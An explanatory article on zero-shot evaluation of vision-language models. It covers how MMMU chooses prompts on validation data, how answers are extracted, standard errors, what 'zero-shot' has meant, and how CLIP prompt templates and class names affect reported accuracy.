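# Zero-shot evaluation of multimodal models: choosing prompts on validation data and the risk of overstating capability

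## How multimodal models are scored, and how MMMU does it

A multimodal model, or vision-language model, is an AI system that takes images, and sometimes video, together with text. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They usually give each model a single score, its accuracy, which is the share of questions it answered correctly. In a zero-shot evaluation, the model gets no training on the benchmark and sees no solved examples before it answers. Evaluators still have to write a prompt, and they often try several on questions whose answers they know and keep the one that scores best. The resulting score may overstate what the model can do, but it may also be closer to the model's real ability than a score from a clumsy prompt.

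### From a question to a score

MMMU (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of college-level problems. In one accounting question, an image shows a table of the Baxter Company's average variable costs per unit at an output of 25,000 units. The model has to work out the manufacturing overhead per unit at 30,000 units and choose among $6, $7, $8 and $9. The right answer is $7, option B.

An evaluation harness (the software that builds the prompts, runs the model, extracts the answers and computes the score) puts this question inside a prompt template, which is wording that stays the same for every question of that type. The template in EvalScope's *MMMU*, the documentation page of one such harness, instructs the model to think step by step and finish with a line giving its letter in a set format. Researchers call reasoning that a model writes out before its answer a chain of thought.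 The file *MMMU / mmmu-pro /prompts.yaml*, which belongs to a harder successor benchmark from the same team, has two templates that would put different instructions around the same accounting problem. One calls for step-by-step reasoning, and the other discourages it, opening with "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly."

The model now produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding rule, usually controlled by a temperature setting, determines which one it chooses. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it draws one at random according to the probabilities. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example with true/false questions in which the probability the model gives to the right answer varies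 uniformly across questions from one third to one. At temperature 1 the model gets two thirds of the questions right on average. At temperature 0 it is right whenever that probability exceeds one half, which happens on three quarters of the questions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 therefore raises the score by about eight percentage points with the same model and prompt.

The model outputs text, perhaps several paragraphs. Answer extraction is the rule or program that reduces this text to an answer the harness can mark, which in the Baxter case is a single letter. The harness then counts the correct answers and divides by the number of questions. For MMMU, Yue and colleagues use micro-averaged accuracy, which gives every question the same weight regardless of subject.

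### Models that match and models that write

That sequence fits models that write their answers. An older family of models does no writing at all. Its best-known member is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained to predict which image goes with which piece of text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a position in a shared space. To classify a photograph, the evaluator writes a short text for every candidate class, by default "A photo of a {label}." with the class name in the slot. CLIP compares the image's embedding *u* with each text's embedding *v* by cosine similarity, which is highest when the two point in the same direction, and converts the similarities into probabilities:

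$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(\cos(u, v_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(u, v_j)/\tau)}$$

Here *k* is one of the candidate classes, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The model predicts the class with the highest probability. It generates no text from which an answer must be extracted, so an evaluator who has fixed the model and the list of classes has little left to choose except the words around each class name.

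Generative models produce written answers, as a chatbot does. LLaVA-1.5, one of the models that Yue and colleagues tested, has a common design. An image encoder produces embeddings, a small connecting network converts them into the space that a language model called Vicuna uses for words, and Vicuna then generates text as if the image were part of its text input. Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, sort models more finely, into four groups by training method, and point out that many models combine methods. For scoring, the form of the output is what matters. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes how leading models moved away from CLIP-style systems, first to language models with a vision component attached and then to models that handle images, video, audio and text in one network from the start of training.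 The scores that developers publish for new general-purpose models therefore come mostly from written answers, and depend on how the text is decoded and how the answer is extracted from it.

### Shots and splits

Evaluations also differ in how much help the model gets beforehand. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) by training it further on labelled examples. A few-shot evaluation leaves the weights unchanged and puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the question. A zero-shot evaluation does neither, but the evaluator still chooses the prompt's wording. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Vision Tasks* (2023) defines zero-shot prediction only by the lack of task-specific fine-tuning, while Yue and colleagues also rule out solved examples. The stricter definition is more useful for models that generate text, because they can be given examples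 in the prompt without any training.

Benchmark builders usually divide their questions too. The validation split contains labelled questions for making choices, such as which prompt or temperature to use. The test split is for the final score, and no choice should depend on it. An evaluator who uses the test questions to pick a prompt may choose one that just happens to suit those questions.

MMMU has 11,550 questions in 30 subjects, from accounting to music, which Yue and colleagues group into six disciplines. They recruited more than 50 university students, who collected about 13,000 questions from textbooks and online sources and wrote some of their own. Because models' web training data might include published answers, the team advised the students to prefer questions whose answers were not right next to them, such as those with answers in a separate document. The team then removed duplicates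 and discarded the roughly 10% of problems it judged very easy. Of the remaining questions, 94% are multiple choice, and the other 689 are open questions answered with a number or a short phrase. The images range from photographs and paintings to circuit diagrams, sheet music and MRI scans, and about 3% of the questions also have images in the answer options.

The team divided the questions like this:

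| Split | Questions | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 150 (5 per subject) | Solved examples for few-shot prompts |
| Validation | 900 (30 per subject) | Debugging, choosing settings, quick evaluations |
| Test | 10,500 | Final score |

For more than two years the test answers were secret, and evaluators had to submit their models' predictions to a server for scoring. The project's code repository, MMMU-Benchmark's *MMMU Benchmark*, records that the team released the answers on 12 February 2026. Since then, only evaluators' own discipline has prevented them from using the test questions to choose a prompt.

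The validation split weights subjects slightly differently from the test split. It has 30 questions from every subject, whereas the number per subject varies in the test split. Technology and engineering, with seven subjects, makes up 23% of the validation questions and 27% of the test questions, while art and design makes up 13% and 11%. Models in the 2023 runs tended to do better on art than on engineering, so a model's validation and test scores can differ a little even if its accuracy in each subject is the same in both.

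### The prompting rule

Yue and colleagues describe their evaluation as zero-shot, without fine-tuning or few-shot demonstrations on the benchmark. If a model's developers provide a default prompt for multiple-choice or open questions, they use it. If a model has no prompt for one of these question types, they engineer prompts on the validation split and use the one that works best there in the zero-shot runs behind their main results.

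The rule applies to each question type separately, so a model's score can depend on both the developers' recommended prompts and the prompts the team finds by searching. If developers recommend a prompt only for multiple-choice questions, the team uses it for 94% of the benchmark and uses the result of its own search for the remaining 6%. If a model comes with no recommended prompts, its whole score depends on the search. The rule also doesn't limit how many prompts an evaluator can try, so one could try three and another three hundred.

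The MMMU rule has a sensible basis, since developers often train a model on questions in a particular format, and an unfamiliar format may put it at a disadvantage unrelated to its knowledge of accounting or music. Using one template for all models would be uniform but not necessarily fair. But the MMMU rule also treats models differently. Some run with the prompt their developers published, which may or may not suit college exams, while others run with the prompt that scored best on 900 labelled questions from the benchmark itself.

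### Finding the answer in the text

Yue and colleagues scored the responses with a rule-based program that searches each one for key phrases, such as numbers and concluding statements, and skips the intermediate reasoning. If the program finds no valid answer to an open question, it marks the response wrong. For a multiple-choice question, it picks an option at random instead.

The code file *InfoChartQA / eval /compare_multiple.py* contains a parser similar to MMMU's. It strips punctuation from the ends of the response and looks for a letter in brackets, such as "(A)". If it finds none, it looks for a capital letter with a space on either side. If that fails too and the response is longer than five words, it looks for the text of one of the options. Rules like these can misread a response. For example, if a response began "A table like this" and had no bracketed letter, the parser would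 take the article "A" for option A. When every step fails, this parser records a dummy value that matches no option, whereas MMMU's guesses at random.

When the scoring program can't read a response, it guesses at random, so a model whose output was entirely unreadable would still score near the random-choice baseline of 22.1% on MMMU's validation split and 23.9% on its test split. When only some responses are unreadable, the score reflects both the model's knowledge and how well it follows the format. Suppose a model would get 56% of four-option questions right if the program could read every response, but one response in ten is unreadable. Random guessing gets a quarter of those right, so the model scores 0.9 × 56 + 0.1 × 25 = 52.9%. A prompt template that fixed the formatting would raise the score by about three points without adding to the model's knowledge.

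How often this happens depends on the model. Experts reviewed 150 errors made by GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model of 2023, and attributed 1% to answer extraction and another 3% to refusals to answer. These shares are small, but GPT-4V was well ahead of the other models in the original experiments, and weaker models may well be worse at following a format.

Guessing also makes results vary slightly, according to MMMU-Benchmark's *Evaluation Guidelines*. With 90 unreadable responses out of 900, marking the same file again would typically shift the score by about half a point. The guidelines also let evaluators extract answers themselves and submit only the final ones. Two teams can therefore run the same model with the same prompt, use the official scoring code, and still report different accuracies.

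### The standard error of an accuracy

Even with perfect extraction, an accuracy depends on which questions happen to be in the benchmark. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger population of questions that the builders could have written. What an evaluator wants to know is the model's accuracy over that whole population, and the score on the benchmark is an estimate of it. The standard error gives the typical size of the estimate's miss. For questions marked right or wrong, with observed accuracy *p* on *n* questions, it is

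$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GPT-4V scored roughly 56% on MMMU in 2023. At that accuracy, the numerator is 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.2464, which gives a standard error of 1.65 percentage points on the 900 validation questions and about 0.5 points on the 10,500 test questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 53% to 59% for the validation result and from about 55% to 57% for the test result. Higher scores have somewhat smaller errors. At 85%, for example, the standard error on the validation questions is 1.2 points.

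Choosing between two prompts means estimating a difference, and both scores contribute error to it. If each prompt ran on its own set of 900 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.65² + 1.65²), or 2.3 points. Running both on the same questions helps, because a question that is hard under one wording tends to be hard under the other and much of the luck cancels. Miller's formula for paired comparisons subtracts this shared part:

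$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of marks. With a correlation of 0.5 the result is 1.65 points again, and a gap of less than about three points between two prompts on the validation split could easily be chance. Two wordings given to one model probably agree more closely than that, which would shrink the error further.

The standard error formula for a single score assumes that the questions are unrelated. Several questions about one passage provide less information than the same number on separate topics. Miller found that accounting for this overlap tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark that asks several questions about each passage.

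All these formulas take the prompt as given. They account for chance in which questions were sampled, but not for an evaluator trying twenty wordings and keeping the best. Yet MMMU's results list models run with their developers' default prompts and models run with prompts chosen by such a search in the same column, labeled zero-shot. This leaves open what a score obtained through a prompt search measures.

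## What "zero-shot" excludes and what it still allows

Researchers took the term "zero-shot" from a branch of image classification called zero-shot learning, where it had a stricter meaning. In zero-shot learning, a model trains on labelled images of some classes and then has to recognise classes it has seen no images of. One standard dataset, Animals with Attributes, has about 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, with 40 kinds for training and the other 10, including the giant panda and the hippopotamus, for testing.

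The model needs to know something about the new animals, so the dataset describes every class by 85 attributes, such as whether the animal has stripes. Many methods learn a function that measures how well an image fits a description:

$$F(x, y) = \theta(x)^\top W \phi(y)$$

Here θ(*x*) is a list of numbers that an image network computes from picture *x*, φ(*y*) is the attribute list of class *y*, and *W* is a table of weights. Training adjusts *W* until the right class tends to get the highest score. At test time the model computes *F* for each of the ten new animals and picks the one with the highest value. CLIP classifies images in much the same way, but it uses the embedding of a short text instead of the attribute list.

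### Tuning on the test classes

Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, tested ten such methods under one protocol because published results were often not comparable and sometimes flawed. They write that choosing a method's settings by its accuracy on the test classes breaks the zero-shot assumption, as does computing θ(*x*) with a network already trained on those classes.

Most of their evidence concerns the second practice. The usual image network had been trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and six of the ten test animals were among those classes. Xian and colleagues made a new split with no overlap, and all ten methods scored lower on it, by 9 to 20 percentage points. ALE, the best method on the old split, fell from 78.6% to 59.9%. The new split also changed the test classes, so some of the drop may have come from harder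 animals. On another dataset, aPY, where 7 of the 12 test classes had overlapped with ImageNet, eight of the ten methods scored higher after the change.

The three researchers forbid tuning on test classes but don't identify a published result that depended on it. They do measure its effect in one case. Using the public code for a method named SSE, they got 64.9% on Animals with Attributes, whereas SSE's developers had reported 76.3%. When they deliberately tuned the settings on the test set, they got 73.8%, a gain of about nine points that still fell short of the published figure.

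Their remedy was to set aside 13 of the 40 training animal classes as a validation split for choosing settings, so a setting had to work on animals that were in neither the remaining training data nor the test data. MMMU's validation split is much closer to its test split because both cover the same subjects, so a prompt that suits the validation split has to generalise only to more questions of the same kind.

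### From unseen classes to unseen datasets

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, acknowledges the older meaning of "zero-shot" but applies the term more broadly, to any dataset the model has not trained on, whatever classes it contains. Visual N-Grams, an earlier system tested this way, reached 11.5% accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP reached 76.2% without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

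The developers made the change because a dataset can stand in for a task, so doing well on an unfamiliar dataset is evidence that general training has taught the model to perform new tasks. They concede that this reasoning suits some datasets better than others. A collection of house numbers from Google Street View measures the reading of street numbers, but it is less clear what real task is measured by CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. They regard the result on CIFAR-10 mainly as a test of robustness to a different sort of image.

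Under the new meaning, a model's training data may include many examples of the test classes. To build CLIP's training set, the developers searched the internet for images whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query. The queries included every entry in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its classes. The developers therefore searched for ImageNet's classes by name, although they used none of its labelled images.

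Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, note that many researchers prefer the name "zero-shot transfer" because the model may well have encountered examples of the classes, though it has had no supervised training on them. Most evaluators still write "zero-shot".

### What the evaluator may still know

Neither meaning of "zero-shot" rules out all knowledge of the task, so this section lists what an evaluator can use and still report a zero-shot score. Here, "labels" means the correct answers to the benchmark's questions or the correct classes of its images.

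| Information | How it enters the evaluation | Are labels consumed? |
|---|---|---|
| Class names or answer options | They define the candidates among which the model chooses | No |
| Answer format | The prompt asks for a letter, a number or a short phrase | No, unless the evaluator compares formats by accuracy |
| Text-only examples | The prompt shows sample answers without their images | Yes, usually a few |
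| Unlabelled images | The evaluator favours prompts that make the model confident on them | No |
| Labelled validation questions | The evaluator scores several prompts and keeps the best | Yes, often hundreds or thousands |
| Related data in training | The developers train on similar images, captions or questions | None from the benchmark if they keep it out, but perhaps many from similar datasets |

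CLIP can't classify anything without class names. Two of the datasets in its evaluation, one of flowers and one of German traffic signs, came with only numbered classes, so somebody had to supply the names. The list of candidates also helps the model by ruling out every other answer. When Xian and colleagues added the 40 training animals to the ten candidates, ALE's accuracy on the new animals dropped from 59.9% to 16.8%, because it often misclassified them as training animals.

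An evaluator can take the answer format from the benchmark's instructions without looking at any labels, but choosing between formats by their scores requires labels. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested models on 507 counting questions and found that the models that write out their answers did better when asked for a number within a range than when given multiple-choice options. They reported the scores from the better format. This was reasonable, because they were arguing that models count poorly, and the weaker format would have exaggerated the problem. But they compared the formats on the test questions, so the reported scores include the effect of a small prompt search.

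Researchers can also search for prompts using only unlabelled images. Allingham and colleagues start with a large pool of templates for a CLIP-style model. They score each template by how strongly each test image matches its best-fitting class, averaged over all the test images. The simplest version of this method fails. On ImageNet, it ranked templates containing the word "person" near the top, partly because such words are common in training captions and match almost any image fairly well. The team corrects for this by subtracting the average match that each template produces, both on the test images and on 20,000 images from a public training set. They then combine the templates, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

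The result beat hand-written sets of templates on ImageNet, four variants of it and 11 more specialised benchmarks. The weights are computed without labels, but the prediction for one image now depends on all the other test images, which an evaluator with a single photograph wouldn't have. Older research calls this a transductive setting, and *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the 2017 review, lists it among its subjects. Labels also influenced the choice of how many images to use. Allingham and colleagues judged 20,000 to be enough because accuracy was already high with that many, and accuracy can only be computed with labels.

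### Two positions on labelled validation questions

The CLIP team used labels far more heavily. They list as a limitation that they "repeatedly queried performance on full validation sets to guide the development of CLIP". These sets often contained thousands of examples, which they call unrealistic for a true zero-shot setting. They also describe their main collection of 27 datasets as somewhat haphazard and "undeniably co-adapted" with CLIP's development, and recommend a new benchmark designed for zero-shot transfer.

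The admission covers more than prompts, since the team could consult the same validation scores when deciding how to build and train the model. They did not estimate how much this improved the results. The effect could be small, because a change that helps on 27 varied datasets probably helps on others too. They still called the evaluation zero-shot, by which they meant only that CLIP had not been trained on the datasets.

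Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) define zero-shot differently in *Flamingo*, which presents a DeepMind model that takes text interleaved with images or video and writes its answers. They argue that validating a prompt requires annotated examples, and that the result "cannot therefore be considered truly zero-shot". In their view, choosing a benchmark prompt by its accuracy on labelled examples is a very basic few-shot learning method, because the evaluator uses the labels to adapt the system to the task. Other ways of using the same labels might have worked better. They also cite research on "true few-shot learning", according to which choosing prompts this way is unreliable when only a handful of examples is available.

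By this standard, a model whose MMMU prompt was chosen by its score on the 900 validation questions has had 900-shot help. That seems right about the number of labels used, but it exaggerates how much the system can learn from them. If an evaluator tries *k* fixed prompts and keeps one, the choice carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information about the labels, because it has only *k* possible outcomes. With 16 prompts that is four bits, whereas the answer key to 900 four-option questions can hold up to 1,800. A few-shot prompt or fine-tuning can pass on much more than prompt selection. The limit rises quickly, though, if the evaluator reads the model's mistakes and writes new prompts in response, because each new prompt can then contain guidance drawn from the questions.

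### Flamingo's substitute

Alayrac and colleagues ruled out prompt validation, but they still had to show Flamingo what kind of answer they wanted. They used two examples from the benchmark with the images removed. For a captioning task, the prompt contains the captions "This is a cat wearing sunglasses" and "Three elephants walking in the savanna", each after the word "Output:". Then comes the image to be captioned and another "Output:" for the model to complete. For question answering, the examples are two questions with their answers.

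This substitute still gives the model information about the task. Its captions and answers are labels, so it fails the test that the team applies to prompt validation, though it needs only two annotated examples. The examples show the model how long an answer should be and how the benchmark's annotators phrase things. This can affect the score directly, because the usual measures for these tasks compare the model's text with text that people wrote. A sample of real questions also reveals something about the subject matter.

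The team's observations confirm that the model uses the examples. Performance was much worse with one example than with two, because the model tended to write something similar to the single example. More than two helped only slightly. On tasks where the model just ranks given answers, it needed no examples. This suggests that the examples mostly convey the form of the answer, which is already fixed in a ranking task. Comparing the real examples with two invented ones in the same style would show whether the real ones contribute anything else.

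Alayrac and colleagues defend the method as no more cumbersome than finding a good description of the task in words. That is fair, and two examples per benchmark are few compared with hundreds of validation questions. But their scores are a borderline case under MMMU's rule against solved examples, because their examples include answers but not images.

### Development benchmarks and untouched ones

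The Flamingo team tuned its prompts on labelled data, but for a group of benchmarks together. It used five of its 16 main benchmarks for development and set aside the other 11, which were not meant to influence any design decision. The five were COCO, OKVQA, VQAv2, MSVDQA and VATEX, which cover captioning and question answering on images and video. The team used separate subsets of each for validation and the final score. It warned that results on the five might still be biased because it had used them to make decisions throughout the project, and it offered results on the other 11 as unbiased estimates.

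Choosing prompts on separate development benchmarks resembles the older rule of validating on separate classes. The prompt that scores best on the development benchmarks raises a held-out score only if it also works on a different benchmark, with other images and often other annotators. Most tasks used one of two plain templates, "Output:" for descriptions and "Question: … Answer: …" for questions. The labelled data therefore mainly contributes knowledge of how to prompt Flamingo in general.

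The separation is incomplete. Some of the 11 involve the same captioning and question-answering tasks as the development group, so they are new datasets more than new tasks. Two of the 11, HatefulMemes and RareAct, have their own prompts. The HatefulMemes prompt includes the text printed on the meme and asks whether the image is hateful, and the RareAct prompt turns a verb and a noun into a caption about a person. Alayrac and colleagues list these as exceptions to their rule but do not say how many wordings they tried. An evaluator could accept the other nine scores as free of benchmark-specific prompt selection and treat these two more cautiously.

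The Flamingo paper raises a further problem with comparing zero-shot scores. BASIC, then the best zero-shot model on ImageNet at 85.7%, was trained on JFT-3B, a huge Google dataset of images with class labels. Flamingo's own CLIP-style image encoder, trained on captions, reached 77.9%. The two models differ in other ways as well, but the Flamingo team had noticed that training on short, label-like descriptions significantly helps on ImageNet and hurts at matching images with full captions. Both models are zero-shot on ImageNet in CLIP's sense, even though BASIC was trained on a task very close to the test.

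### Concepts in the training data

A model's training set may contain the test images themselves or many other images of the same things. CLIP's developers checked for test images in the training set by searching for near-duplicates of the images in 35 datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and overlap rarely changed a dataset's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain they detected was 0.6 points, on a bird dataset with 12.1% overlap. They could not verify how many duplicates their detector missed among the 400 million training images, but copied images don't seem to explain CLIP's scores.

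The second form matters more. CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which a simple classifier using raw pixels does better. When the developers searched CLIP's training set, they found almost no images that looked like MNIST. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the problem of generalising to unfamiliar data, and mostly avoids it by training on so much data that little is unfamiliar.

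Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, turned this suspicion into a measurement. They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 evaluation tasks and counted the training examples in which both the image and its caption contained each concept. They did so for five training sets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of them CLIP models and the rest image generators. For the CLIP models, accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency *f*:

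$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds the same number of points, *b*. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples takes 900 more, and gaining another *b* points takes a further 9,000. The pattern held with bare class names, with CLIP's default template and with a set of 80 templates, so better prompts did not remove it. It also held for models trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test sets, although overall accuracy fell substantially.

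Udandarao and colleagues conclude that such results don't amount to zero-shot generalisation. They are right in the older sense of the term, because most of the concepts appeared in the models' training data. However, the team averaged accuracy over groups of concepts with similar frequency, which makes the trend look smoother and hides how much individual concepts depart from it. Rare concepts may also be harder for reasons other than their rarity. The team's test set of 290 rare concepts, *Let It Wag!*, includes the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which would be difficult to tell from their relatives even with plenty of training pictures. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on this test set than on ImageNet, but the gap was narrower for larger models.

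Later studies tested whether a model must also have seen concepts together. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected test photographs whose objects had each occurred in training but never all in the same example. CLIP found the right photograph for a caption about as often with these as with familiar combinations. Its success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies, which a single rare object pulls down. If one object has a million examples and another has a hundred, the mean is only 10,000. This is a real form of generalisation, but it is limited by how well the model has learned each object.

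Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found a larger effect of combinations. They generated 200,000 images, each showing an object to be classified beside a second object, and measured how much more often the objects' names occurred together in training captions than chance would predict. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower for the most unusual 5% of pairs than for the most usual 5%. This is compatible with the finding by Wiedemer and colleagues, who gave the model a caption naming both objects, so each was a clue, whereas in Qu and Xie's test the second object was a distraction. An unusual pairing seems to lower accuracy without making recognition impossible.

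The effect also appears in models that write their answers. Qu and Xie trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with a CLIP image encoder whose training data they could inspect. On two question-answering benchmarks, the model's accuracy on open-ended questions was 15 points lower when the concepts rarely occurred together in that data. Its language model and its further training on conversations and questions did not make up for the encoder's weakness. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* extends the finding from objects to skills. People who write captions seldom count things or say what is to the left of what, and Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of captions in one web-scale dataset describe a spatial relation visible in the image. The open models they tested scored on average 54 points below people on questions about position, number, time and negation. Larger models and datasets alone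 did not close the gap, but training data collected with instructions to mention such things helped. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) also links accuracy to word frequency for emotions.

A zero-shot test can include many actions that the model has already seen in training. In *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, Guo and Wray (2026) examined a model that matches first-person kitchen videos with descriptions such as "cut onion". The model had not trained on the test dataset, but 8,648 of the 9,668 test queries (89%) used a verb and noun that had occurred together in its training data. It did better on these queries than on new pairings, and better still on pairings that had occurred often. The benchmark can also give half credit for the right noun with the wrong verb. Guo and Wray improved the retrieval score by adjusting matches according to how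 often each action had occurred in training, but the model became little better at telling "cut onion" from "wash onion".

An evaluator usually can't make such counts for a commercial model, because its developers keep the training data private. Public data may be a usable substitute. Udandarao and colleagues found strong correlations, from 0.63 to 0.97, between concept frequencies in four public training sets, even though the sets differed greatly in size and filtering. Qu and Xie applied counts from a public dataset to the standard LLaVA-1.5, whose image encoder comes from OpenAI and was trained on unpublished data. The counts still separated easy questions from hard ones, with gaps of 10 and 13 points on the two benchmarks.

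## Prompt templates in models that match images to text

An evaluator can change the words around a concept's name, but not how often the concept appeared in a model's training data. The effect of that wording is easier to isolate in a model like CLIP than in models that generate their answers.

### From a class name to a prediction

CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with that of each filled-in template, such as "a photo of a beagle." The encoders scale all embeddings to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product: multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. The model predicts the class

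$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \; u \cdot T(t(k))$$

where *u* is the image embedding, *t*(*k*) is the template filled with the name of class *k*, and *T* is the text encoder. Converting the similarities into probabilities doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect the prediction.

An invented example with three coordinates is enough to show how a template can change the predicted class, though real embeddings have hundreds. Suppose the first coordinate stands for dogs, the second for sport and the third for a short muzzle. A photograph of a boxer, the dog breed, has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6), and the candidate classes are "beagle" and "boxer".

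| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| "beagle" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| "boxer" | (0.48, 0.80, 0.36) | 0.60 |
| "a photo of a beagle, a type of pet." | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet." | (0.768, 0.28, 0.576) | 0.96 |

With bare class names, the model answers "beagle" because the word "boxer" mostly suggests the athlete. The template moves the text embedding for "boxer" away from sport, so the same model correctly labels the same image "boxer".

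### Why "a photo of a" helps

A bare name works badly partly because it can be ambiguous and partly because CLIP learned from captions, which seldom consist of a single word. Allingham and colleagues describe prompt engineering as a way to reduce this mismatch between the evaluation and the training data. A phrase like "a photo of a beagle." is closer to a typical caption than "beagle" alone.

Templates produce large gains by the standards of the field. CLIP's developers reported that templates, together with the averaging described below, added almost 5 percentage points on average over 36 datasets. For ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model, Allingham and colleagues give an ImageNet accuracy of 64.18% with the class name only, 66.92% with "A photo of {}." and 68.57% with a set of 80 templates. Their own runs gave 63.94%, 66.37% and 68.31%. Their software resized images slightly differently from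 the original code, which had little effect here but a large effect on some other datasets.

A template can also reduce accuracy. On ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, "A photo of {}." lowered the same model's accuracy from 74.9% to 73.8%. This is unsurprising, since few of the images are ordinary photographs of the object. It is harder to explain why the template cut the accuracy of LiT, a similar model from Google, from 90.4% to 82.1% on a dataset of car models. On ImageNet, it made almost no difference to LiT. A template's success with one model on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will help with another model or dataset.

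### Averaging many templates

CLIP's developers avoided relying on one template by averaging several, a method they called prompt ensembling. With *P* templates, the text embedding for class *k* becomes

$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} T(t_p(k))$$

and the model compares the image with this average. The evaluator computes it only once per class. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 80 templates require 80,000 text embeddings, but after that each image needs the same 1,000 comparisons as with a single template.

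An evaluator can average the similarities between an image and a class's texts, or average the text embeddings, scale the result to length 1 and compare that with the image. Even with the same list of templates, the two methods can give different predictions. In the example, the "boxer" texts have a mean similarity of (0.60 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.78, so "beagle" wins again with 0.80. But the two "boxer" embeddings point in somewhat different directions, so their average has a length of only about 0.95. Scaling it to length 1 raises the similarity to 0.82, and "boxer" wins. Allingham and colleagues give a formula that averages the similarities. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, use the cosine with the average embedding, which doesn't depend on that embedding's length.

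Volkov and colleagues also measured how much each template contributes. They tested SigLIP 2, a 2025 model of the same type as CLIP, on ImageNet's validation images:

| Text for each class | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name only | 83.4% |
| "itap of a {}" ("I took a picture of a {}") | 84.5% |
| "a bad photo of the {}" | 84.0% |
| "a photo of the large {}" | 82.3% |
| "a photo of the small {}" | 81.8% |
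| "art of the {}" | 81.4% |
| "a {} in a video game" | 80.0% |
| "a origami {}" | 79.9% |
| Average of the seven templates | 85.0% |

Five of the seven templates do worse than the bare class name, but averaging all seven does better than using any one of them. With 50,000 images, the standard error of each score is under 0.2 points, so chance in the sample of images explains little of these differences. Volkov and colleagues suggest that templates like the origami one add useful variety for some images.

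Research on richer descriptions also suggests that variety matters. Pratt (2023), in *What Does a Platypus Look Like*, replaced hand-written templates with descriptions of each class generated by the language model GPT-3. For example, one described a marimba as a large wooden percussion instrument resembling a xylophone. *Waffling around for Performance* replaced descriptions written by language models with random words and characters, and found comparable gains. At least some of the benefit must therefore come from averaging over many different texts, regardless of the information they contain about the class.

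Evaluators also choose the class names, which matter more than the templates for SigLIP 2. CLIP's developers replaced ImageNet's original WordNet names with a clearer list. With no template, switching to their list raised SigLIP 2's accuracy from 81.1% to 83.5%. Averaging seven templates then added 1.5 points. OpenAI's *Prompts for Image Classification*, a file with the class names and templates for 26 of CLIP's other datasets, contains similar rewording. In a dataset of satellite images, one class is "residential buildings or homes or apartments", and in a dataset of facial expressions, the class "happy" also has the name "smiling". A report that gives only the template would omit these class names.

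### Where the 80 templates came from

The ImageNet set includes plain variations such as "a cropped photo of the {}." as well as templates about graffiti, sculptures and video games. OpenAI's lists for other datasets vary a lot in length, with one template for the bird dataset Birdsnap, 18 for CIFAR-10 and 34 for Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects and animals. Some templates are specific to their dataset, such as "i love my {}!" and "a photo of my clean {}." for car models.

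People wrote these templates with the help of labelled data. Allingham and colleagues call the hand-written sets "highly optimised and manually tuned on labeled validation sets", and say the tuning took a year. This is consistent with the CLIP team's admission that it repeatedly checked validation scores during development. The practice was not unusual. Maniparambil, Vorster and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing CLIP with GPT-4*, describe prompt engineering for such models as drawing on domain expertise and a validation dataset. OpenAI's file lists the templates its researchers kept, but not the ones they tried and dropped.

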